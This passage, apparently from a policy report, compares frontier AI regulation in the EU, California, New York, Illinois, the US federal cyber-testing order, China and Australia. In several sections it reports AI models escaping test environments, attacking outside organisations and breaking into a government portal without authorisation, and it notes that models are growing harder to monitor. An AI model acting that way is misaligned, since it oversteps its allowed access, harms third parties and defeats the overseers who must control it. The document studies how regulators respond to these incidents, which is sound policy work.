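The code also covers who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of these provisions, distinguishes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the risk management works. The company must give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

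The code is a management-based rule with a fairly detailed testing procedure but no pass mark. The company sets the level of risk at which it would hold a model back. The AI Office can object to poor reasoning or weak testing, but the code contains no figure that it can hold the company to.

By August 2025 the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

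Signing the code gives a developer less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. A signatory can point to the code as evidence of compliance, and the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow it and may consider their commitments when setting fines. But the preamble to the Omnibus describes such codes as having "limited legal effect" and confirms that they give no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore still decide that following the code was not enough, and it has reason to want that freedom because tests are changing so fast.

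### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information. If those are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The evaluators can get access through an interface or to the source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, and it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

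The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million. That is a serious sum even for a frontier developer, unlike the $4 per car that carmakers risked under American law in 1966. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying false information, which closes the access gap, at least in law, for models on the European market.

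However, the Commission has no power to approve a model before release, and the company's report may not reach the AI Office until the model goes on sale. The Commission would usually evaluate the model later, when companies across Europe may already depend on it. Withdrawing it would then be disruptive, as stopping General Motors from selling cars would have been, so the Commission may find it easier to impose a fine or demand an extra safeguard.

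The AI Office's capacity is also limited. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help, with separate contracts for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, wider social risks and software to test AI agents. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it. Legislators evidently saw a shortage of staff too, because in the preamble to the Omnibus they call on the Commission to give the Office enough permanent employees with deep technical expertise. Outside contractors can help run an evaluation, but someone at the Office has to judge whether a company's objections to the result are sound.

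### The first enforcement steps

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents and that the Office found the documents insufficient.

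In October the Office began sending formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. They covered the security of test environments, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It asked them about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, a problem AISI had found in its own tests.

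On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. As of 6 December neither had opened. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

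It is unclear whether the Act applies to what happened. It exempts models developed "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that clause unchanged. The clause hardly fits a model that a company means to sell. A separate clause excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which fits an escape during a test better. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but a company can argue that it meant to keep the test in a closed environment.

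People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies have also signed the code, which commits them to assess risks during development as well as after release, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act. If the companies' reading prevails, the Commission's powers will largely not cover the stage at which, according to AISI, serious risks now begin to emerge.

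A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers to the requests now risks a fine, which it did not under Britain's voluntary arrangements. But the Commission learned of both incidents because the companies disclosed them, and it has yet to announce its own evaluation of any model.

### Late standards and industry's influence on them

Because the standards were late, people screened by high-risk AI systems for a job or a benefit will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection. It is harder to establish that industry wrote too much of the standards. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members on the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI. About 55% worked for companies or consultancies, and 9% came from civil society.

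The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported that the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry in September 2025 after the group complained to her. According to CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*, the complaint said that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balance of interests.

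The Commission said it does not interfere in the standards bodies' work. In a January 2025 letter to the same group, the European Commission (2025) wrote that it was not responsible for the content these bodies produce, and could only endorse a finished standard or decline to. That position is awkward because the standards carry so much legal weight. In March 2024 the Court of Justice had confirmed, in a case about free public access to standards for toys, that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2026), asked in April whether the Commission could legally require more openness while the bodies were still drafting. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records that in November she asked it to secure more openness.

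A majority of company employees on a committee does not prove that they weakened the text, since they may be there because they know how the systems work. Only one harmonised standard has been published, so there is little finished text to judge. There is also no good evidence that companies stalled the drafting. The difficulties that Pouget and Zuhdi described in 2024 would have slowed a committee of academics too. Just Security argues that industry participants have an incentive to keep specifications loose, but outsiders cannot check whether they acted on it because the minutes are closed.

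Late standards also give industry more influence. Just Security gives the example of an agency that uses AI to look for benefit fraud when no standard sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier will choose a rate and document it, and a court that later has to decide what the law required may have nothing else to go by. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and no outside benchmark existed that might have forced it to stop sooner. To speed up the work, however, CEN and CENELEC reduced the number of people drafting and removed a vote, which gave outsiders less chance to object.

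For high-risk systems, delay has so far been more damaging than imperfect standards would have been. Authorities could have enforced an imperfect standard, critics could have challenged it, and the Commission could have replaced the worst parts with its own specifications.

For frontier models, by contrast, independent experts wrote the code, it was only two months late, and enforcement began on the original date. Yet companies still choose the level of risk they will accept, run most of the tests and report the results. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on the developers' own declarations. As Uuk reports, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about their computing power and evaluation results. The Commission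 already has the legal power to check these claims, so it most needs people who can run the tests and a budget to pay them.

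## 2025 to 2026: American state laws and voluntary federal tests

The European Commission can demand access to a frontier model and fine a developer that refuses. No American regulator has comparable powers, because Congress has not passed a general AI law. Three states and the White House have acted instead. California, New York and Illinois let each company write its own safety rules, require it to publish them, and can fine it for breaking them. The White House had security agencies develop a test of models' hacking ability, but companies may decline to take it and the public may not see it.

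### What California requires

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate frontier models, and convened a group of experts to advise on an alternative. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Newsom signed the resulting law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It left out many of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025).

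*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish some basic facts about it, report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

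SB 53 is a management-based rule. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses, the protections it applies when a model reaches one, its use of outside assessors, its security against theft of the model, and the risks of using the model inside the company. The developer must then follow the framework and review it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

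When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. California therefore receives some information about unreleased models, which the EU's Act may not cover, but only through summaries the company writes.

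Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get round monitoring counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report the break-in to California.

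Employees are the state's other source of information. A developer may not punish staff who work on the risk of such incidents for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections are strong but cover a small group, and engineers on other teams have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

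The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. A company with annual sales of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The EU could fine the same company about $600 million.

### A promised test that never happens

Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help people develop biological weapons, and that the company will wait for the results before releasing the model. A rival launches early, and the company releases its next model without the test.

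To win a penalty, the Attorney General has to show that the law covers the company, that the promise was in force on the day of release, and that the test did not take place. The promise is on the company's website, and the release summary has to cover the company's assessments and the role of outside evaluators. If the summary doesn't mention the laboratory, the Attorney General can make most of the case from these two public documents. If the company falsely claims in the summary that the laboratory ran the test, that is a separate violation, but the state would probably need an employee or the laboratory to come forward.

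The Attorney General does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, or that the test would have found anything. The main attraction of the states' approach is that a court can decide whether a company did what it promised, even though nobody has a reliable test for this hazard.

The company can still escape the promise by changing its framework, which it may do at any time. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could drop the promise, release the model the next day and announce the change three weeks later. The Attorney General would then need internal records to show whether the company had made the change before the release.

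The state can do much less if the promise was weak from the start. Suppose the framework committed the company only to assess biological risk by whatever methods it considered appropriate, and the company gave the model a short written quiz. The company has kept its promise, so the Attorney General cannot use SB 53 to demand a better test, delay the release or have the model withdrawn. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill set no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The Attorney General also cannot write rules to fill the gap, because legislators removed that power from the final bill. The Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations from January 2027, but only about which models and companies the law should cover.

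SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment to use an outside laboratory is easy to enforce, while a vague one carries almost no legal risk. Coglianese and Lazer found a similar incentive in management-based rules generally. But publishing the frameworks gives companies a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare them and see whose is weakest.

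### What New York and Illinois add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally a different kind of law from California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and release reports.

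The most important difference is who administers the law. New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad power to make and enforce rules. The office could presumably use that power to specify how much detail a framework needs, which nobody in California can do. It probably could not impose a pass mark, because its rules must implement the Act, which contains none.

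Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
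| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the terms of the audit. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially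 complied, explains any material deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

In the example of the skipped test, an auditor would ask for the laboratory's results and find none, so the state would no longer have to wait for an employee to speak up. This improves on California's law, and on the European rules that let TÜV Rheinland certify PIP's breast implants without looking at the purchasing records. But the audit is annual, so the violation might be discovered months after the release, when the company has already moved on to another model. The Attorney General also receives only the redacted report.

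The auditor can do little about a company's weak promises. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the audits as checks that companies comply "with their own standards". The auditor may recommend better procedures for complying with the law, but does not have to test a model or judge whether the company set its danger threshold too high. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. But a process can work as intended and still measure the wrong thing, as the safety assessment for the 737 MAX showed.

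Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have but AI evaluators mostly don't. Other states are trying to supply them. In 2026 California passed one law to set up working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and another to create a register of AI auditors and bar anyone not on it from the work. Virginia ordered a study of licensing. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois and California measures, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they sign a company's accounts. Its example is Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after the Enron scandal, but the risk to its reputation had not stopped it from approving Enron's accounts.

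These laws matter beyond the three states because a developer is unlikely to write a separate framework for each. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Definitions vary more widely elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that a consensus is emerging across countries and states, but that they still disagree over key definitions and scope.

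All three states also let certain federal requirements substitute for their own, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). In California this applies only to incident reporting. Illinois requires any federal substitute to include comparable independent audits, so a federal rule without them would not release a company from the Illinois audit unless Congress overrode the state law.

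### "Trust but verify" after a year

Supporters of the approach worry that legislators may lock in a bad rule if they regulate too early, or act too late to prevent harm if they wait for better evidence. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) presented SB 53 as a way to generate the missing evidence. Singer developed the argument with a larger group at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). They argue that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state should let them design their own risk management, make them disclose the evidence behind it, and check what they say.

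John Bailey reached a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. His endorsement carries some weight because the institute favours free markets and is generally sceptical of regulation.

The published frameworks could also help a future regulator, as engineers' existing tests helped the officials who wrote the first car standards. If several developers publish similar testing commitments and keep them for a few years, a legislature could require other developers to match the best of those commitments.

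Critics reply that the companies set their own standards. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own assessment that the law "does a little, not enough".

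The first year supports the critics on verification. In California the state can receive reports and sue, but SB 53 gives it no right to test a model or send in an auditor. The public has also seen little of the evidence that the law was supposed to generate. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until January 2027. Meanwhile, the risks became more concrete. Singer and colleagues note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They want California to build up its evaluation system, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. (One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another the state office that receives the incident reports.)

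*Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and emergency power to shut AI systems down. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, now wanted minimum standards that companies did not write themselves. SB 53 was not necessarily a mistake, since Newsom had already called it insufficient in 2025 and it gave California a reporting system that a stricter law could use.

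### The federal test

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the benchmark is classified.

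A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The early release is meant to let hospitals, banks and utilities use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get a similar model.

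The 30-day access period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days would be just long enough to fit the 20 working days that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations.

The order's threshold depends on what a model can do, while the states' threshold of 10²⁶ operations measures only how much computing went into it. A small, efficient model that is very good at hacking could therefore qualify as a covered frontier model under the order but escape the state laws. But the state laws include biological weapons and loss of control, which the order's test does not cover.

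The order does not oblige any company to take part, and under one clause it cannot be read as authorising a licence or any other mandatory approval. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much official apparatus it creates. TechTarget, a trade publication, questioned whether companies that want government contracts would feel free to refuse. Refusing has probably become harder since September, when the White House wanted American agencies to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers got them.

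The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework. A White House official said the work had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date on which companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

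### Can a secret threshold be a standard?

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A realistic hacking test may use software flaws that nobody has fixed, or a copy of a network the government wants to protect. Publishing such a test would help attackers and show them which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous. The tasks could also end up in models' training data.

These reasons are weaker for the threshold. Describing a threshold could reveal something about American defences, but a general description need not. OpenAI, for example, publicly describes its "Critical" level without listing the test tasks. When EPA added undisclosed tests after the Volkswagen scandal, it kept the emission limits public, so manufacturers still knew which limits their cars had to meet and could measure emissions in any conditions they chose. Under the 2026 order, both the test and the threshold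 are classified.

A secret threshold can still trigger cooperation. The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", and crossing the threshold leads only to a request for access, which a company that disagrees with its classification can decline. Because the order creates no duty and no penalty, it sets up a test but not yet an enforceable standard.

Secrecy would become a much bigger problem if Congress made access compulsory. A company could not reliably tell beforehand whether the law applied to its model, and a judge would struggle to decide whether the NSA had applied the threshold correctly. Developers would be worse off than the carmakers in *Chrysler*, who could run the disputed crash test themselves. Congress could reduce this problem by giving the criteria to company employees with security clearances and letting a judge review disputes in private.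 Outsiders would still not know whether a model without the label had scored below the threshold or had never been tested.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. Combining the two jobs is not unusual. NHTSA, for example, writes the brake standard and also tests cars against it. But anyone can read that standard, repeat the test and challenge the agency in court, as carmakers did over the crash-test dummy. The NSA's double role matters more because these ways of discovering an error are unavailable.

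The Federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when approving cloud services for federal use. The assessors would probably catch technical errors, such as a benchmark task that does not measure what the NSA thinks it does. They would offer less protection against government pressure, because the NSA already works with them and belongs to the department that would appoint them.

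The Federation also criticises the lack of criteria for choosing trusted partners. Partners can start repairing their systems with a new model before everyone else, and security firms among them gain an advantage over their competitors. Applicants the government rejects have no published rule to appeal to. The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on the work a partner does, which the institute could do without revealing anything about the hacking test.

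## 2023 to 2026: China's numerical self-tests and Australia's bill

Unlike the classified American benchmark, China's pass marks for chatbots are published, as is the number of questions a company must ask its chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. A standards committee derived these numbers from broad political duties. Australia announced requirements for frontier models in November 2026 but has not yet introduced a bill. It has no frontier developer of its own and will depend heavily on tests that others run.

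### Turning duties into percentages

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued interim rules for generative AI. Providers had to uphold "core socialist values", prevent discrimination and respect other people's rights. These duties are about as hard to check as the EU's demand for "appropriate statistical properties". Article 17 also required a security assessment and registration for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people.

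TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, worked out what the assessment should contain. It published a draft in October 2023 and the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the following February. The final text lists 31 risks. Eight concern illegal or politically forbidden content, from subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

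The provider then has to reach these marks:

| What the provider tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
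| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a provider cannot reach it by adding a filter that deletes bad answers. People must grade one sample and software another. The provider must also update the question banks about once a month.

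The first refusal test uses questions about the political and discrimination risks, which the model should refuse. The second uses questions the model has to answer, on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and customs, among other subjects. A provider that blocked every mention of Chinese politics would do well on the first test and fail the second. The same pairing would be useful in any test of safeguards, because a model that refuses everything could pass a test of refusals alone despite being useless.

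The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, kept all these marks. It extended the question banks to every language and type of content a service offers, including images, audio and video. However, only the 90% mark and a 5% limit on illegal or "unhealthy" content in each source of training data are in the requirements. The bank sizes, sample sizes and refusal rates are now in an appendix of reference methods.

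TC260 took about seven months to get from the interim rules to a final text, while CEN and CENELEC have spent more than three years on the standards for the EU's AI Act. TC260 had chosen something easier to measure. Comparing a chatbot's answer with a list of nine kinds of discrimination is much easier than establishing whether a hiring system treats applicants fairly. The government had also already decided which political content to prohibit, so the committee did not have to.

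Companies helped write both documents. Of the 41 organisations listed as drafters of the 2025 standard, 23 are companies, about the same share as on the European committee. They include Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei. The others are universities, research institutes and government bodies, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. No consumer or civil rights group is on the list. Providers gained some freedom in the later text. In 2024, TC260 told them to take measures such as suspending a user who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each provider set its own limits.

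### Who grades the test

The provider writes the questions, runs the test and grades the answers, or hires an assessor to do so. Under the 2024 document, the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance must sign an in-house report. The provider submits this report when it registers the service.

Missing a mark does not automatically prevent registration. Under the 2024 document, a provider that falls short can explain what it has done and how it plans to comply later, and the conclusion in the report is then "partially met". The 2025 standard grades each item as compliant or non-compliant. Neither document attaches a penalty to a missed mark, and the "T" in the 2025 standard's number, GB/T 45654, marks it as a recommended standard. The legal force comes from the interim rules, which let the authorities warn a provider, order it to correct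 a fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC staff had visited one company to audit its model. An employee said the model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and passed the second time after a months-long process. If that experience was typical, a provider can meet every published pass mark and still not know whether it will be able to register.

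A company that tests its own model can write easy questions. The 2025 standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it, but does not require the final assessment to use different questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text into English, considers it unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

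### Harmful answers and dangerous abilities

An overall percentage can hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose a provider's bank has the minimum 2,000 questions, including the minimum 50 on each political risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 on each. A model could give an unacceptable answer to every question on three of those risks and still score about 92.5%.

A 10% allowance may be tolerable for offensive content, where the harm depends largely on how much of it people see, but it makes no sense for instructions on making a pathogen, where one good answer to the wrong person could be enough. Because the tests grade answers to questions, they would also reveal little about whether a model can break into a network on its own, as GPT-6.2 Astra did.

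In one sentence of the 2024 document, TC260 tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to focus on the possible use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document gives no test or number for these risks, and the requirements of the 2025 standard do not repeat the sentence. China could set pass marks quickly because its officials can recognise forbidden content when they read it. Nobody can recognise a dangerous capability that way, and setting a precise percentage would not supply the missing test method.

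On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training and internal use, whereas a company has to register only when it wants to serve the public. TC260 could add a bank of questions about weapons within months, but a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would take much longer.

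### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The government learned of the breach only in September, when OpenAI disclosed it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

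The government ordered an inquiry by the prime minister's department. The department's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had been constructive since its first notice, but that both the timing and the method of that notice were inadequate. It also found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but could not identify a new kind of incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the breach was, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough. A faster notice would so have helped only if the receiving agency had known whom to tell.

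### What Australia has announced

In July, before the government knew of the breach, Albanese had promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department is to draft them, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* includes a legal obligation for large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply.

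On 10 November Albanese added duties for frontier developers. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, and notify the government quickly of incidents. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties".

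None of this is law yet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, counts six obligations but expects legislation only in early 2027, with the penalties still unspecified. The announcement also did not specify who may evaluate a model, what the evaluator must measure, or what result would keep the model off the market. Without those details, developers would have to give evaluators access but would not have to meet any safety requirement as a result of the evaluation.

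The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but some of them commit it only to considering a measure. For example, PM&C recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Albanese went further and promised to make incident reporting compulsory. According to Xinhua, the review also recommended considering criminal penalties for egregious breaches.

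A duty to report incidents suits a government that cannot test models, because the regulator only has to establish when the company discovered an incident and when it reported it. The law would need to define an incident carefully, since California's definition might not have covered OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The law would also need a way to uncover incidents that companies conceal, because Australia learned of the Medicare breach from the company responsible.

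### Regulating models that others build and test

Australia's AI Safety Institute is to monitor and test AI, share information and advise regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. But the frontier developers are abroad, and they decide whether the institute can see a model before release. The government's best leverage over them is access to the Australian market. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. The law could, for instance, require a qualified evaluator to test a model before a company sells it. The regulator would then have to judge the evaluator and the report, which takes fewer people than running the test.

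The EU has similar leverage over a much larger market. A developer that found Australia's conditions too costly could release its model there late or not at all, and Australian companies and agencies would bear much of the loss. The government says it still wants frontier developers to invest in Australia. PM&C recommended encouraging them to do research and safety work in the country to increase the government's leverage. More local work would give the regulator more contact with the companies' engineers, but the government would also have more to lose from a dispute.

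A condition on sales also cannot stop an AI agent outside Australia from breaking into an Australian website. The promised security controls are meant to apply during development too, but a regulator would struggle to enforce them against a company with no business in Australia. Open-weight models are even harder to control.

Recognising foreign results would let Australia avoid repeating expensive tests. Its medicines regulator can already base its evaluation of a drug on a report from a comparable overseas regulator, while making the final decision itself. Countries that apply the UN regulation on automated driving will also accept one another's approvals. But frontier models have no such approval. AISI does not certify models as safe, the American cyber benchmark is classified, and developers send their reports under the EU's code to the AI Office.

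Australia already relies informally on findings from elsewhere. In April 2026 the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised organisations about Claude Mythos, citing Mozilla's report that the model had identified 271 vulnerabilities fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser. The Centre added that the model often failed to progress in more complex or divided networks without further human guidance, and concluded that existing defences still worked when set up properly. GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded on AISI's hardened but undefended network, which makes the advice less reassuring but does not refute it. If Australia gave foreign results legal force, it would have to specify which version of a model they covered and when they expired.

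Shared testing would let Australian officials help produce the results. Australia is a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Other members include Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the European Commission. For the first joint exercise, British, American and Singaporean experts tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on its academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts and its performance in several languages. The US Commerce Department reported that seemingly minor differences in method, and in how the testers hosted the model, could affect the results. A country therefore cannot safely rely on another's score unless it also uses the same testing procedure.

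Members of the network can divide up the work, compare methods and test languages that a single institute might neglect. These exercises work well with open-weight models, but the network cannot compel developers to provide unreleased ones, and an institute that gets one under an agreement with the developer may not be free to share it. Australia would have no better claim to early access than Britain. Any plan that relied on AISI's results would have stalled in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

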